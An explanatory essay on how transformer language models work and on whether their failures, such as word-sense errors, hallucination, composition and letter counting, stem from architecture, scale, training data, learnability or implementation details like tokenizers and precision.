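# Which limits of transformer language models come from the architecture, and which from implementation or scale

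## How a transformer language model works and five causes a failure can have

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. Chatbots and coding agents run on such models, nearly all of which use the transformer, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. The best are very good. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post for GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the model has to finish jobs at a computer's command line.

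When a transformer fails at a task, some people blame the design and expect larger versions to do no better. Others expect the next model to succeed, or think the test was at fault. They disagree partly about facts and partly about what "architectural" means, and both disagreements are easier to follow if you know how the network works.

The architecture is the fixed design that specifies which operations the network performs, in what order, and where information can flow. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers in this design that training sets. The largest models have trillions of them. Two networks can have the same architecture but different values for every weight.

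### From a sentence to the next word

Before the network processes the sentence "The angler drove to the bank", a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts it into tokens from a fixed list. Tokens are often fragments of words (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*), so a tokenizer might well produce seven tokens: The, ang, ler, drove, to, the, bank. The network receives the identity of each token but not its letters.

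The network then looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. At this point "bank" has the same vector whether the text is about rivers or money.

The vectors alone carry no word order, so the classic design adds a second vector that depends only on the position. Writing $w_i$ for the token at position $i$, the input to the first layer is

$$x_i = \text{embedding}(w_i) + \text{positional encoding}(i)$$

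with $i = 7$ for "bank". Some recent designs do without this step. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has no explicit positional encoding in any layer, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, points out. The rule about earlier and later tokens described below already gives such a network some information about order.

Next come the layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention is a weighted look back at the text so far. From the vector at each position the network computes three new ones, by multiplying with learned matrices: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update position $i$, it compares the query at $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

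$$s_{i,j} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{i,m}}}, \qquad y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The formula leaves out a final learned matrix that maps $y_i$ back to the usual vector length. In an invented example, the scores at "bank" are 3 for "ler", 1 each for "drove" and "bank" itself, and 0 for the other four. The weights are then 68% for "ler", 9% each for "drove" and "bank", and a little over 3% for each of the rest, so most of the information that reaches "bank" comes from the position of "ler". A layer runs several of these comparisons, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and adds the results to the vector already there.

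The condition $j \le i$ in the sums is the causal mask, which prevents each position from drawing on later ones. So the vectors at "bank" are the same whether the sentence goes on "to fish" or "to pay in a cheque", and any correction has to happen at the later words.

The feed-forward part works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one learned matrix, sets negative entries to zero, and multiplies by another:

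$$\text{ff}(x) = W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

At "bank", this step could turn a blend of "bank" and "angler" into something like "riverside". The network also adds this result to the existing vector and passes the sum to the next layer, which has the same form and usually its own weights.

After the last layer, the network uses the vector at the final position to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, such as a full stop or "and". The software around the network picks one token, often with some randomness, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Each run through all the layers is called a forward pass and yields one token.

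The weights start out random. In pretraining, developers feed the network a very large body of text and have it predict the next token at every position. Gradient descent then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. If the text reads "The angler drove to the bank", for example, the probability of "bank" after "The angler drove to the" goes up a little. Later stages train on behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and some check on the outcome supplies the feedback. Raschka describes this for computer use. The model gets a task and a screenshot and outputs a mouse or keyboard action, then software carries out the action and returns a new screenshot. This repeats until the task succeeds or fails, and that result becomes the training signal. After training, the weights stay fixed while people use the model.

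### Fixed depth, and one direction of travel

A forward pass goes through the same number of layers regardless of the text's length. Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, and never from later tokens to earlier ones.

A layer updates all positions at the same time, so a step that needs the result of another step must happen in a higher layer. In the angler example, the first layer can combine "ler" with "ang" into something like "angler". But in that same layer, "bank" can only use "ler" as it entered the layer, when it was still a fragment. In the second layer, "bank" can use "angler" and shift towards the river meaning. If the text continues with a question about a cash machine, "ATM" can use the river reading from the third layer on. A real network would spread this work out less neatly, but the same constraint would apply.

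Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) explain in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* how long inputs can use up a model's layers. If each new piece of text updates a result that the next update depends on, the result sits higher in the stack each time, until no layers are left. Some chains of updates have shortcuts. For example, one layer can pool seven numbers at once instead of adding them one at a time. Whether the number of layers limits a given task often depends on whether the task has such a shortcut.

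A model can get around the limit by writing intermediate text. If it first outputs "he is going to a river bank", those words become input tokens, which the next pass processes from the first layer on. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, describes a reasoning model as writing intermediate text to a scratch pad, which then goes back through all the layers to produce the next steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite results proving that transformers with such intermediate tokens are strictly more powerful than transformers without them. A claim that transformers cannot do something is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the model may write before it answers. Mozer and colleagues accept that written reasoning works but call it a "cop out" for inferences that people make without noticing, such as picking the right sense of a word.

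Looped transformers send the vectors through the same layers several times, which increases the depth but usually leaves it fixed. Raschka's examples are Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice for 44 layer applications, and Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, which runs 48 layers four times for 192. Kahn reported that OpenAI loops part of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has not published the details, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

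Transformers now vary in architecture, so a proof about the classic design may not hold for newer variants. In the November 2026 version of Kimi K3, 69 of 93 layers use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing against every earlier token. The other 24 use sparse attention, which selects at most 2,048 earlier positions. K3's feed-forward part is a mixture of experts, which activates 16 of 896 sub-networks, according to Kimi (2026). Outsiders can't get these details for most closed models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Google, OpenAI and xAI, among others, no points for basic information about the model, including its architecture.

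### Five causes

A failure can come from any of the following, or from several together.

- An implementation limit comes from a choice around the network: the tokenizer, the number format of the weights, the maximum input length, the prompt. Kimi, for instance, warns that K3's output may become highly unstable if the surrounding software does not pass the model's earlier thinking back to it.
- A scale limit shrinks or disappears with more parameters, more data or more computing power, while the design stays the same.
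- The data or the training objective can be at fault. The network has learned what its examples and rewards taught, and they taught the wrong thing or left something out. Other examples or another reward would repair the failure at the same size.
- A failure of learnability means that weights which solve the task exist, but training on a finite amount of data does not arrive at them.
- A failure of expressivity means that no setting of the weights in this design solves the task, at least beyond some input length.

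The boundaries between these causes need some care. Suppose a ten-layer network fails on a chain of eleven dependent steps, and adding two layers fixes the failure. That network's limit is one of scale. But if some longer chain still causes failure however many layers are added, the architecture has an expressivity limit. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a 2026 work on impossibility results, makes a similar distinction, using "expressivity" for what the architecture can represent, independent of training, and "capacity" for what a network of a given depth and width achieves. The line between data and learnability is less clear. The problem is the data if a reasonable number of better examples fixes the failure, and learnability if training still stalls with as many good examples as anyone could supply. People can fairly disagree about the cases in between.

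### Two senses of "architectural"

Strictly, an architectural failure is a failure of expressivity, meaning that the design rules the solution out. The term is also used loosely to include failures of learnability, where the design allows the solution but training does not find it. Much of the disagreement about what transformers can do comes from people using the term in different senses.

Parity is the standard example of a gap between what a transformer can compute and what it can learn. The task is to report whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. A person can write down transformer weights that compute it, but *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that training cannot learn it once the inputs are long enough. The proof starts from the random weights at the beginning of training. For long inputs, a network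 with such weights almost surely has many strings on which flipping any single symbol leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such strings, since every flip changes the answer.

The same proof covers a function called FIRST, which depends only on the first symbol of the string. Nobody thinks that looking up the first symbol is beyond a transformer in ordinary use, so the result's practical importance should be treated with caution. The theorem applies only past some length, which could be far longer than anything a user types.

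The loose sense is still sensible, because a change of design can make a solution learnable, and people who design networks treat trainability as part of their job. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which compares transformers with designs that mix in recurrent layers, is guided by the thesis that an architecture should be as expressive as possible while remaining trainable and scalable. The usual test for an architectural limit is whether the failure persists as parameters, data and compute grow within one design, and goes away when the design changes. A failure of learnability can pass this test just as a failure of expressivity can. But theory has mostly addressed expressivity. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) describes much of the work on what transformers can encode as largely detached from the question of how a model would learn it in training, and Kolaitis and Sengupta count linking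 theory to real trained models among the field's central challenges.

### One failure, five explanations

In 2025, Mozer and colleagues tried a longer version of the angler's sentence on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. They wrote that Fred had taken the day off, got out his fishing pole and driven to the bank, and asked whether he should wear boots or sandals. The model gave footwear advice for a river bank. When they then asked whether Fred would find an ATM there, it answered that this was highly likely, since most banks have one. It gave no indication that it was now using a different meaning of "bank".

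The cause could lie in the implementation. The model sometimes answered the question correctly, so the random choice among probable tokens may have determined the answer, and a different sampling setting might have given a consistent one. The software might have run the model without having it write any reasoning first. It might also have cut the start of the conversation, including the mention of the fishing pole, before the second question, which is unlikely in a chat this short but easy to check.

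Limited scale could also explain the error. Mozer and colleagues note that newer and more powerful models are much less prone to it, and a model with more layers would have more of them left to use the right sense of the word after working it out. But newer models usually also differ from older ones in their training data and methods, so the improvement doesn't establish that size is the cause.

The failure could come from the training data. In ordinary text, "bank" and "ATM" often appear together, while an ATM on a river bank is rarely mentioned. Pretraining rewards the probable continuation, which is that a bank has an ATM. Later training may have made this worse if it rewarded each answer for how helpful it looked on its own, because agreeing with the previous answer then earned no reward. A few thousand conversations that penalize the flip might be enough to remove it. Mozer and colleagues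 suspect that developers have already trained some models on another of their examples, a number-guessing game.

On the learnability explanation, weights that avoid the failure exist, but training didn't find them. The fishing pole is mentioned only a few words before the bank, so a network could in principle settle on the river sense in an early layer. In 2025 experiments described by Mozer and colleagues, Lepori and colleagues read out intermediate vectors from Gemma2-9B, a much smaller Google model. The vector at "bank" still mixed both senses in the shallow layers and settled on the river only deep in the network. If training kept producing this late decision however many examples penalised it, the failure would be architectural in the loose sense.

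Mozer and colleagues' reading points to expressivity as the cause, since they write that the example "reveals a fundamental limitation of the core architecture". When "bank" acquires its meaning in the upper layers, the lower layers at every later word cannot use it. By the time the river reading becomes available at "ATM", the association between banks and cash has already shaped the answer. For one ambiguous word, this is far from a proof that no weights would give the right answer. The claim that no weights would work gets stronger as the conversation grows and each reply comes to depend on the one before it, because the number of layers stays the same.

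## The argument that scale will not remove some failures

Mozer and colleagues trace the "bank" error to the depth at which the word gets its meaning, which they attribute to the model's design. Others who expect some failures to persist at scale give different arguments. Four are common, and each rests on its own premises, so evidence that refutes one may not refute the others.

### Proof, persistence, mechanism and comparison

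An argument from proof starts with a theorem that no setting of the weights in a given design computes some function once the input is long enough. If a task people care about contains this function, a network of that design fails at the task at such lengths, whatever its training. In January 2025, Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* described theorems of this kind by Binghui Peng and colleagues, about composing facts such as who Chopin's father was and when that man was born. Peng said that a larger model solves harder problems but fails again when the problems are made larger. The practical effect therefore depends largely on the size of the problems people pose, which a theorem about arbitrarily large problems doesn't settle.

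One argument, which needs no theorem, is that some failures have appeared in model after model as they grew, and the next models will differ mainly in size, so they will fail too. The best-known numbers come from Nouha Dziri's team at the Allen Institute for AI. In early 2023, GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. On a logic puzzle about who lives in which house, it always succeeded with two houses, succeeded 10% of the time with four, and never succeeded with five. The team then trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplications. It did well on the combinations of digit lengths in its training data, but got only 2% right when a four-digit number came before a three-digit one, a combination missing from that data. These failures are real, but a failure that scale is slowly removing looks just like a permanent one if you check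 partway through.

An argument from mechanism shows that a part of the architecture causes the failure and adds that this part stays the same at every model size. Mozer and colleagues argue this way, as do Song, Han and Goodman (2026), whose survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* attributes some of the models' sensitivity to the order of information to the causal mask, whatever the training data. The argument also assumes that the network cannot work around the obstacle, which people seldom defend. For example, the mask prevents the model from using later words when it processes "bank", but the model can still correct its interpretation when it processes those later words.

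One argument is that people do certain things using some structure in the mind or brain, and that a transformer, which lacks this structure, will not do them until someone builds the structure in. A current version is based on the brain's separate networks for language and reasoning. The argument holds only if there is no other way to do these things, or if training cannot produce the structure by itself.

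### Limits that bind any finite learner

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious recent argument from proof in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. They list five failures they expect to survive scaling. Models make up facts (hallucination), use less of a long input than they can nominally accept, complete familiar patterns where a problem calls for inference, and lose accuracy when they work from retrieved documents. Models that handle both images and text also lean too heavily on the text. Mohsin and colleagues trace all five failures to undecidable problems, too few training samples, and the finite capacity of finite networks.

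Their proofs about hallucination begin with an old trick called diagonalization. Take any list of models $h_0, h_1, h_2, \ldots$ that a computer could print out, and number all possible questions $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$ Now define the correct answer to question $s_i$ as something other than what model $h_i$ replies:

$$f(s_i) \neq h_i(s_i) \quad \text{for every } i$$

Every model on the list then gets at least one question wrong. The argument is valid, but the "correct" answers are defined from the models' own replies so that they differ, and $f$ has nothing to do with arithmetic or geography. The theorem shows that for every list of models, there is some function that none of them gets entirely right. It doesn't show that any particular function is beyond every model, and for any computable function, some program gets it right.

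A companion theorem states that each model fails on infinitely many questions. The printed proof uses question $k$ to target model number $k \bmod (k+1)$, which is always $k$, so it again guarantees only one error per model. Targeting models 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on instead repairs the proof.

Mohsin and colleagues base their undecidability argument on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop running. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If a model erred on only finitely many cases, adding a table of the right answers to those cases would make it a perfect decider, which Turing ruled out. So the model must err on infinitely many cases. The same is true of every computer program, and of people if human thinking is computable. The theorem also applies only to models that must answer yes or no. A model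 that may answer "I don't know" can leave questions open without ever making up an answer.

The limits on capacity and samples apply equally to people. There are far more possible functions than programs of any fixed length, so a network of fixed size cannot store most of them. Facts with no pattern, such as the birthdays of a million strangers, have to be learned one by one, so the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to the number of facts. A person can't guess a stranger's birthday either, and we don't consider that a defect in the brain's design. People look it up, and a model with a search tool can do the same. Mohsin and colleagues accept that such tools reduce the errors, though not to zero.

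They also write that their diagonalization results hold for any architecture. That is a good reason not to call hallucination an architectural limit, since a limit is usually called architectural when a different design would remove it. If hallucination follows from these theorems, no change of design will remove it.

The part of the argument that does concern transformers is about long inputs. Attention weights add up to one, so a relevant token has to compete with all the irrelevant ones. If the relevant token has score $s$ and $N$ others each have score 0, its weight is

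$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + N}$$

and it needs $s = \ln N$ to get half of the total. That is 6.9 for a thousand distractors and 13.8 for a million. The required margin grows, though slowly. Sparse attention, as in Kimi K3, caps the number of distractors but then has to pick the right positions.

Mohsin and colleagues also give causes for the same failure that lie outside attention, including the training data. In a large collection of web text, with a window of 2,048 tokens, fewer than 20% of the training pairs link tokens more than half a window apart, so the network gets little practice at long distances. They attribute the weakness in inference largely to the training objective, which rewards a probable next word. So there is a strong case against attention itself for only one of the five failures, and that failure is also partly due to the data.

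### A model that may write, and what it costs

The most general reply to these arguments is that a transformer with written reasoning is a general-purpose computer. Such a computer only has to read a bit of memory, change it, select where to go next, and repeat. One forward pass can carry out one round of this, with the text written so far serving as the memory. Given enough room for text, some setting of the weights will therefore run any algorithm. Every model has a maximum input length, which limits the room in practice, but a laptop's memory is also limited.

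If this is right, anyone who says a transformer can't do some computable task, even when it can write out intermediate steps, is claiming that training won't find the right weights. The strongest theorems don't address whether training will find them. Haotian Ye and colleagues proved that step-by-step writing extends what a transformer can compute, because it turns one large problem into a series of small ones. But according to Quanta Magazine, Ye cautioned that this does not mean real models will learn to solve the harder problems.

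*Why the Architecture of LLMs Makes Them Bad at Deep Thinking*, a 2025 essay, concedes in the discussion below it that almost any architecture would work if scaled up enough, but judges the necessary scale to be far out of reach. On this view, a deep problem is a search through a space that grows exponentially. With ten options at each of twenty steps, for example, there are $10^{20}$ paths. Only training explores such spaces, and it takes a great deal of compute. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, could do it because a computer can simulate Go, but most problems worth solving have no simulator. Progress on one deep problem also need not carry over to the next.

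This argument is better than the claim of impossibility but riskier, because an estimate of cost can turn out wrong within a year or two. The essay predicted that the necessary breakthroughs would take more than ten years, and described models as about as smart as a shrimp once they left their learned patterns. GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score the following year is hard to reconcile with that description. But a critic in the same discussion had predicted that companies would turn to recurrent designs if the single forward pass proved to be the bottleneck, and Kahn reports that OpenAI loops part of Astra. So the essay can still be defended on the ground that something in the architecture had to change.

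### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

The oldest argument from comparison dates from 1988, almost thirty years before the transformer. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made it against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind as a network of simple connected units.

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, start from the fact that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They call abilities that come in such families systematic. Someone who learned English by memorizing a phrase book would lack this trait, since they could learn one entry and miss the next. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain systematicity by proposing that a thought, like a sentence, has parts, and a mind that can put the parts in one order can put them in another. The networks of the time had only units that excited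 or inhibited one another. Such a network might have one unit for John as the one who loves and another for John as the one who is loved, with no special connection between them, so it could have one thought and lack the other. Because people are never like that, Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought.

Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded that a network could implement a system of symbols, much as a circuit implements a program. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) build on this concession in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*. In their reading, a training method that reliably produced well-behaved networks would refute the argument, but a single such network would not.

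In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 episodes, each with its own small invented language and randomly generated rules. In each episode, the network was given 14 example instructions with their outputs and had to work out the outputs for new instructions. In one such language, "dax" means a red circle, "lug" means a blue circle, "fep" repeats the preceding word's output three times, and "kiki" swaps the outputs on either side of it. "Dax fep" therefore produces three red circles, and "dax kiki lug" produces a blue circle followed by a red one.

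Twenty-five people took the same kind of test and gave the rule-following answer 80.7% of the time. The best of ten training runs produced a network that did so 82.4% of the time when it sampled its answers, and every time when it gave its most probable one. The most important comparison for judging whether the architecture is to blame comes from SCAN, a benchmark that turns commands into actions. In one of its tests, the training set shows "jump" only on its own, and the model must then handle commands such as "jump twice". A transformer with ordinary training got 99.27% of these wrong, while Lake and Baroni's got 0.22% wrong. They changed how the network takes in its study examples, to fit the longer sequences, but used only standard transformer parts, so the cause of this failure was mostly in the training.

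The same method had an error rate of 100% on outputs longer than those in training and on some new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni say that it does not extend to kinds of generalization that the network was not trained on.

In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (November 2026) found a failure within the range the model had practised. They retrained the model and matched its high benchmark score, at 95.2%, but 178 of the 200 test languages used combinations of rule types that had already occurred in training, with new words attached. They then showed the network two rules, one that reverses its arguments and one that keeps their order, along with examples of the two combined. The network handled three reversals in a row, but on reverse, keep, reverse it scored 0%, mostly answering as if all three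 rules were reversals. When asked about the inner part and the outer step separately, it got both right in 98.8% of cases. It seems to have reused familiar patterns instead of composing the rules.

Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the 1988 challenge remains open, which seems right as a statement about guarantees but is weak evidence about scale. They doubled the network's width on the standard benchmark, which added 2.1 percentage points, but did not try this on the chain of rules. The network is roughly a millionth the size of the largest language models and writes no intermediate steps. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, got both parts right in only 6.9% of cases, so swapping the transformer for that design doesn't help. Willkomm and colleagues also leave open whether broader practice would fix the failure or only move it somewhere else.

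Work on much larger networks bears on a different premise, the claim that networks have no parts-and-whole structure inside. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for it in seven language models. If a network simply added up word vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same total. A solution from 1990 gives each word, or filler, a vector $f_i$ and each position, or role, a vector $r_i$, and multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other before adding:

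$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

If the role vector is (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object, the product puts the numbers for "cats" in the first column of a grid when cats chase dogs, and in the second column when dogs chase cats. The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ then turn the grid into the kind of vector the network uses.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the networks' internal vectors, replaced the vectors with the formula's output, and found that behaviour changed little or not at all. When they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The fitted formula also worked for a word in a role that word had never held during fitting, which would be strange if the network stored each combination separately. The models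 acquired this structure by predicting text, without anyone designing them to have it.

*Systematicity redux*, an article on Fodor and Pylyshyn's original challenge, presents their defenders' reply as a dilemma. A network that cannot explain systematic thought fails as a theory of the mind, and a network that explains it by implementing a language of thought is no alternative to that theory. On this reading, the 2026 finding supports the symbolic side in cognitive science. But an implementation produced by ordinary training is enough to show that the transformer's design does not rule out systematicity, whichever theory of mind is right. The remaining challenge is reliability, since a model can represent the parts and their places correctly and still fail to apply two rules in the right order.

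### The record of predictions

Arguments like these are old enough to compare with how later models performed. Around 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published lists of simple questions about everyday situations that GPT-2 and then GPT-3 got wrong, and he took them as evidence that purely statistical models were a dead end. The next version of the model got many of the listed questions right. Marcus agreed that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but held that they still lacked a model of the world. In 2022 he offered to bet that he and a colleague would find plenty of reasoning failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4.

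Marcus offered the bet to a supporter of scaling, who declined because he expected Marcus to win. The supporter argued that a model a hundred times larger had done noticeably better, and that the lists did not identify any kind of problem that a still larger model could never solve. He also put the questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%. He gave a 66% chance that some deep-learning language model would make few or no embarrassing errors of this kind by 2030, but only a 40% chance that general intelligence would require no further change of paradigm.

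The 2026 debate is milder than the headlines about it. The survey by Song and colleagues defines fundamental failures as ones that are "usually intrinsic to LLM architectures", yet it attributes the models' cognitive biases to human errors in the training text, the causal mask, and later training on the judgments of biased human raters. On reasoning about other people's minds, the newest models it discusses include GPT-4o and o1-mini, both from 2024. Song told Live Science, in *'Not how you build a digital mind'*, that scaling alone is unlikely to resolve all reasoning failures, and that human-level reasoning may take new architectures along with better training. Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute, who did not work on the survey, said that "we've basically found the limits of transformers". Nanni also calls written reasoning a trick, next-token prediction in disguise. No test score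 could count against that claim, because it is about what the process is, not what it achieves.

Astra's score on research-level mathematics shows that the particular failures cited in these statements were poor predictors of where progress would stop. It is also evidence against any broad claim that systems based on transformers cannot carry out long chains of dependent steps.

Past failures have been fixed, but this does not show that scale fixed them. Between GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra, developers added parameters and data, but also reinforcement learning, written reasoning and, if Kahn's report is right, looped layers. These fixes therefore do not refute Song's claim that scaling alone will not remove all failures, which would be true if even one persisted. Developers can also train on published errors, so fixing one example may not mean that similar ones are fixed. And arguing that the sceptics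 will be wrong because they were wrong every time before assumes that a past pattern will continue, as does arguing that a failure will persist because it has persisted so far.

### What a testable claim has to specify

Most of these disputes could have been shorter if the claims had been narrower. A claim that a failure will persist as models scale should name a task, and preferably a way to generate new test cases, since fixed questions soon end up in training data. It should also say which ability is missing. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of whether language models can stand in for specialized networks, distinguishes describing a structure, preserving it in the representation, computing with it, and learning it efficiently from realistic data. "Transformers can't compose" could deny any of these. McCoy and colleagues tested whether models preserve structure, and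 Willkomm and colleagues tested whether they compute with it, so the two results don't conflict.

Anyone who claims that scale will not remove a failure also has to give the size of the input, because a failure at five houses and one at five hundred call for different explanations. They have to say whether the model may write before it answers, and how much, and what stays fixed while the model grows: the design, the training data, the wording of the question. In an experiment that Rezaee cites, Fatemi and colleagues kept the model, the task and the graph (a network of linked points) the same and changed only how the text described the graph. Accuracy changed by between 4.8 and 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. People can also credit the wrong part of a system for its success. When Tan and colleagues took the language model out of three well-known forecasting systems, the much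 smaller systems that remained did as well or better.

Finally, anyone making the claim has to say in advance what result would prove it wrong. Willkomm and colleagues' chain of rules can serve as an example. Suppose the claim is that a transformer trained in Lake and Baroni's way, answering without intermediate text, stays below 10% accuracy on alternating chains of three rules with at most eight symbols in and eight out. The claim covers models from 1.4 million to 1.4 billion parameters, all trained on the same 100,000 languages. These thresholds are arbitrary, but the test needs some. If accuracy reaches 90% somewhere in that range, the limit was one of scale. If it doesn't, but the same network reaches 90% after training on more varied chains, the limit came from the data. If neither helps and a different design succeeds on the same episodes, the limit on this task came from the architecture.

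## Ruling out the tokenizer, the settings and the test

Testing for an implementation limit doesn't require training a model. You keep the weights, change one thing outside the network and ask the same questions again. If the failure goes away, the existing weights could already do the task, so the architecture can too. The main risk is that the change does part of the task itself. For example, a calculator removes a model's multiplication errors without showing that the network can multiply.

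### Letters and digits inside tokens

According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, language models until recently would confidently give the wrong number of r's in "strawberry". If the tokenizer cuts the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", the network receives only three token identities. To answer, it must have learned that "str" contains one r, "aw" none and "berry" two, and then add these up. Ordinary text rarely spells out its words, so the network has to learn this from sources like word games, typos and spelling lessons.

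Tokenization hides a word's letters from the model, which makes counting them harder but not impossible. Larger models seem to be better at the spelling part of the task. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) tested whether models could list the letters of a single token, and it used models of about 7 billion parameters because models of about 3 billion had spelled too badly in first trials. Counting is a separate difficulty. On *CharBench* (2025), a benchmark of letter-level questions, counting accuracy depended strongly on how often the letter occurred and less on how the tokenizer had split the word, which suggests that hidden letters are not the whole problem.

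A more direct test feeds in each letter as its own token. Typing "s t r a w b e r r y" in a chat window has roughly this effect. Models trained on ordinary tokens cope with such input, and *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) traces this to the inner layers, where the network rebuilds a representation of the whole word and works from that. So even when given separate letters, these models mostly don't work letter by letter. A network trained on characters or bytes from the start would make a cleaner comparison, but it needs its own training run and its inputs are several times longer, so the tokenizer would not be the only thing that changed.

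*From Tokens To Agents* describes the strawberry error as a past problem, though it says modern models still use tokenizers that cut words into fragments. Something other than removing the tokenizer must have fixed the error, so tokenization alone never made the right answer impossible.

Arithmetic gives stronger evidence that the tokenizer is at fault. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had separate tokens for every number of one, two or three digits, and the tokenizer grouped digits from the left. It split 1234567 + 76543 into 123, 456, 7 and 765, 43. The last tokens, 7 and 43, have different numbers of digits, so the tokens don't line up by place value. Grouping from the right gives 1, 234, 567 and 76, 543. The model can then add 567 and 543, write 110 and carry 1, much as people do with single digits.

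Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, forced the second grouping by putting commas in the numbers. This raised accuracy on addition from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. The models also recovered much of the loss by converting one grouping into the other in writing. Most of the errors therefore came from the tokenizer, and the lower scores understated how well a transformer can add.

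### Rounded numbers

Computers store weights and vectors with a limited number of digits. A common 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps eight significant binary digits, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits. An attention head that gives equal weight to every position in a string of 1,000 zeros and ones can output the share of ones, which is 0.600 for a string with 600 ones and 0.601 for a string with 601. In bfloat16 both values round to 0.6015625, whereas a 32-bit format keeps them distinct. After rounding, later layers receive the same value for both strings, so a network that relied on this output to compute parity would get one of them wrong.

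Proofs that a transformer with written reasoning can run any algorithm often assume unlimited precision. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) makes this assumption too, but it cites a proof by Li and Wang that a constant number of bits is enough if the input window is long enough. Precision is therefore probably not a hard barrier for a model that is allowed to write out its reasoning. Low precision can still make a particular run fail. Many people download models compressed to 8 or 4 bits per weight, and a failure in such a copy is weak evidence about the architecture unless the uncompressed version fails too.

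### The wall at 2,048 tokens

Some limits attributed to the architecture come from a model's maximum input length. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Transformer Scalability Crisis*, ran 118 models on inputs of 128, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. They report that 88.1% of the models could process 512 tokens, 44.9% could process 1,024, and none could process 2,048. They call this an absolute boundary for current transformer architectures under their test conditions, and attribute it to the resources attention needs, which roughly quadruple when the length doubles.

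Transformers in general are not limited to 2,048 tokens of input. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) lists the input limits of six recent models, which range from 128,000 tokens for Kimi K2 to 1,048,576 for Gemini 3 Pro, 512 times the supposed limit.

The choice of models explains much of the result. The tests covered 50 text generators, such as OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and Falcon, and 34 members of the BERT family, which are older networks that analyse text instead of continuing it. Another 34 models were mostly specialized or compressed versions of similar designs. The largest model tested has 7.1 billion parameters. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran everything on a Mac's graphics processor and counted a model as failing if it ran out of memory or hit a software limit.

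The paper doesn't state each model's maximum input length, but the developers publish these figures. BERT accepts 512 tokens because it looks up each position in a learned table with 512 rows, so it was certain to fail at 2,048. Other ways of encoding position have no such table, and a later section compares them. OPT and Pythia accept 2,048 tokens. Longformer and BigBird, which were designed for long documents, accept 4,096, so a length setting cannot be why those two failed.

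Those models probably failed because of the test software. Memory is an unlikely cause, since reported use rose by only 12% to 17% between 512 and 1,024 tokens in the categories that ran, and stayed near or below one gigabyte. The code models failed at every length, including 128 tokens, although one of them, CodeBERT, has the same design as RoBERTa, a member of the BERT family that ran. Supposedly, 79.4% of the BERT family succeeded at 1,024 tokens, which a position table with 512 rows doesn't allow, so the software may have silently cut the text to fit. The paper also gives the number of models that handled 1,024 tokens as 53 in one place and 64 in another.

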